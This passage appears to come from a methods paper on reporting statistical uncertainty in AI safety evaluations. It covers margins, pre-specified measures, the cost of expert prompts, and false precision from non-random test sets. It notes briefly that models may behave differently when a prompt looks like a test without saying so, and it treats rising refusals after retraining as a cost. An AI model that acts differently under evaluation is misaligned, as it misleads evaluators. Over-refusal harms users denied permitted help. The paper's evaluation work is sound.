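"Worse" should mean that the whole interval lies beyond the margin, as in the procedure Fitzgerald recommends. For an image model scored with FID, the bias correction row would name the extrapolation method and the sample sizes. If the developer claims that the retraining method is safe in general, the variance row has to include repeated training runs.

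The developer should specify the claim, population, reference, sample size, estimator and margin before testing. Krishnamachari advises choosing one primary measure in advance and reporting all secondary measures, flattering or not. This stops a developer from testing five measures of usefulness and presenting only the one that held steady.

Even a properly completed table may not change decisions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes the *evalstats* software package for analysing automated grades, leaves open whether people would ignore uncertainty even if the intervals were well calibrated. A separate line for the verdict at least makes "undecided" harder to overlook than a wide interval.

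### Cost and false precision

Most of the template takes little extra work to fill in, since the developer already knows the reference model, the sample size and the item-level results. The expensive parts are expert prompts and human grades. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 each. At that price, 1,840 dangerous scenarios would cost over $7 million. Many safety prompts are much cheaper to write, but a small developer may still not be able to afford enough of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that what evaluators with limited resources should prioritize is still an open question.

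A developer who can run only 300 scenarios can still publish the 1.2-point limit on the possible loss, along with the verdict "undecided". That may be enough to release the safeguard if it prevents a large and well-measured harm, because the developer and readers can compare that benefit with the possible loss.

The more serious objection is that an interval can give false precision. It describes the error from sampling prompts at random from a population, but hand-written prompts are not a random sample of any population. Suppose retraining raises refusals by 0.2 points on everyday requests and by 8 points on medical ones. In a test set with 2% medical requests, the average rise is 0.36 points, and a large enough sample would show equivalence within 1 point. In a hospital where 40% of requests are medical, refusals would rise by 3.3 points. Adding more prompts from the same source would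 only narrow the interval around 0.36.

Sampling from real traffic and publishing results by topic both help support the usefulness claim, and results by topic let a hospital reweight them for its own use. The harm claim is harder to support because attackers look for requests that work. An average over experts' scenarios does not measure the risk from someone who tries hundreds of approaches and keeps the one that succeeds. Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that they can do so without mentioning it in their answers.

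Leaving out the interval would not fix these problems, and the reader would then know neither the sampling error nor the population. The population row should therefore be specific enough for a reader to object to it. A reader who sees "dangerous requests, as written by 12 experts" can ask what the experts failed to think of, but "safety benchmark" is too vague to prompt that question.
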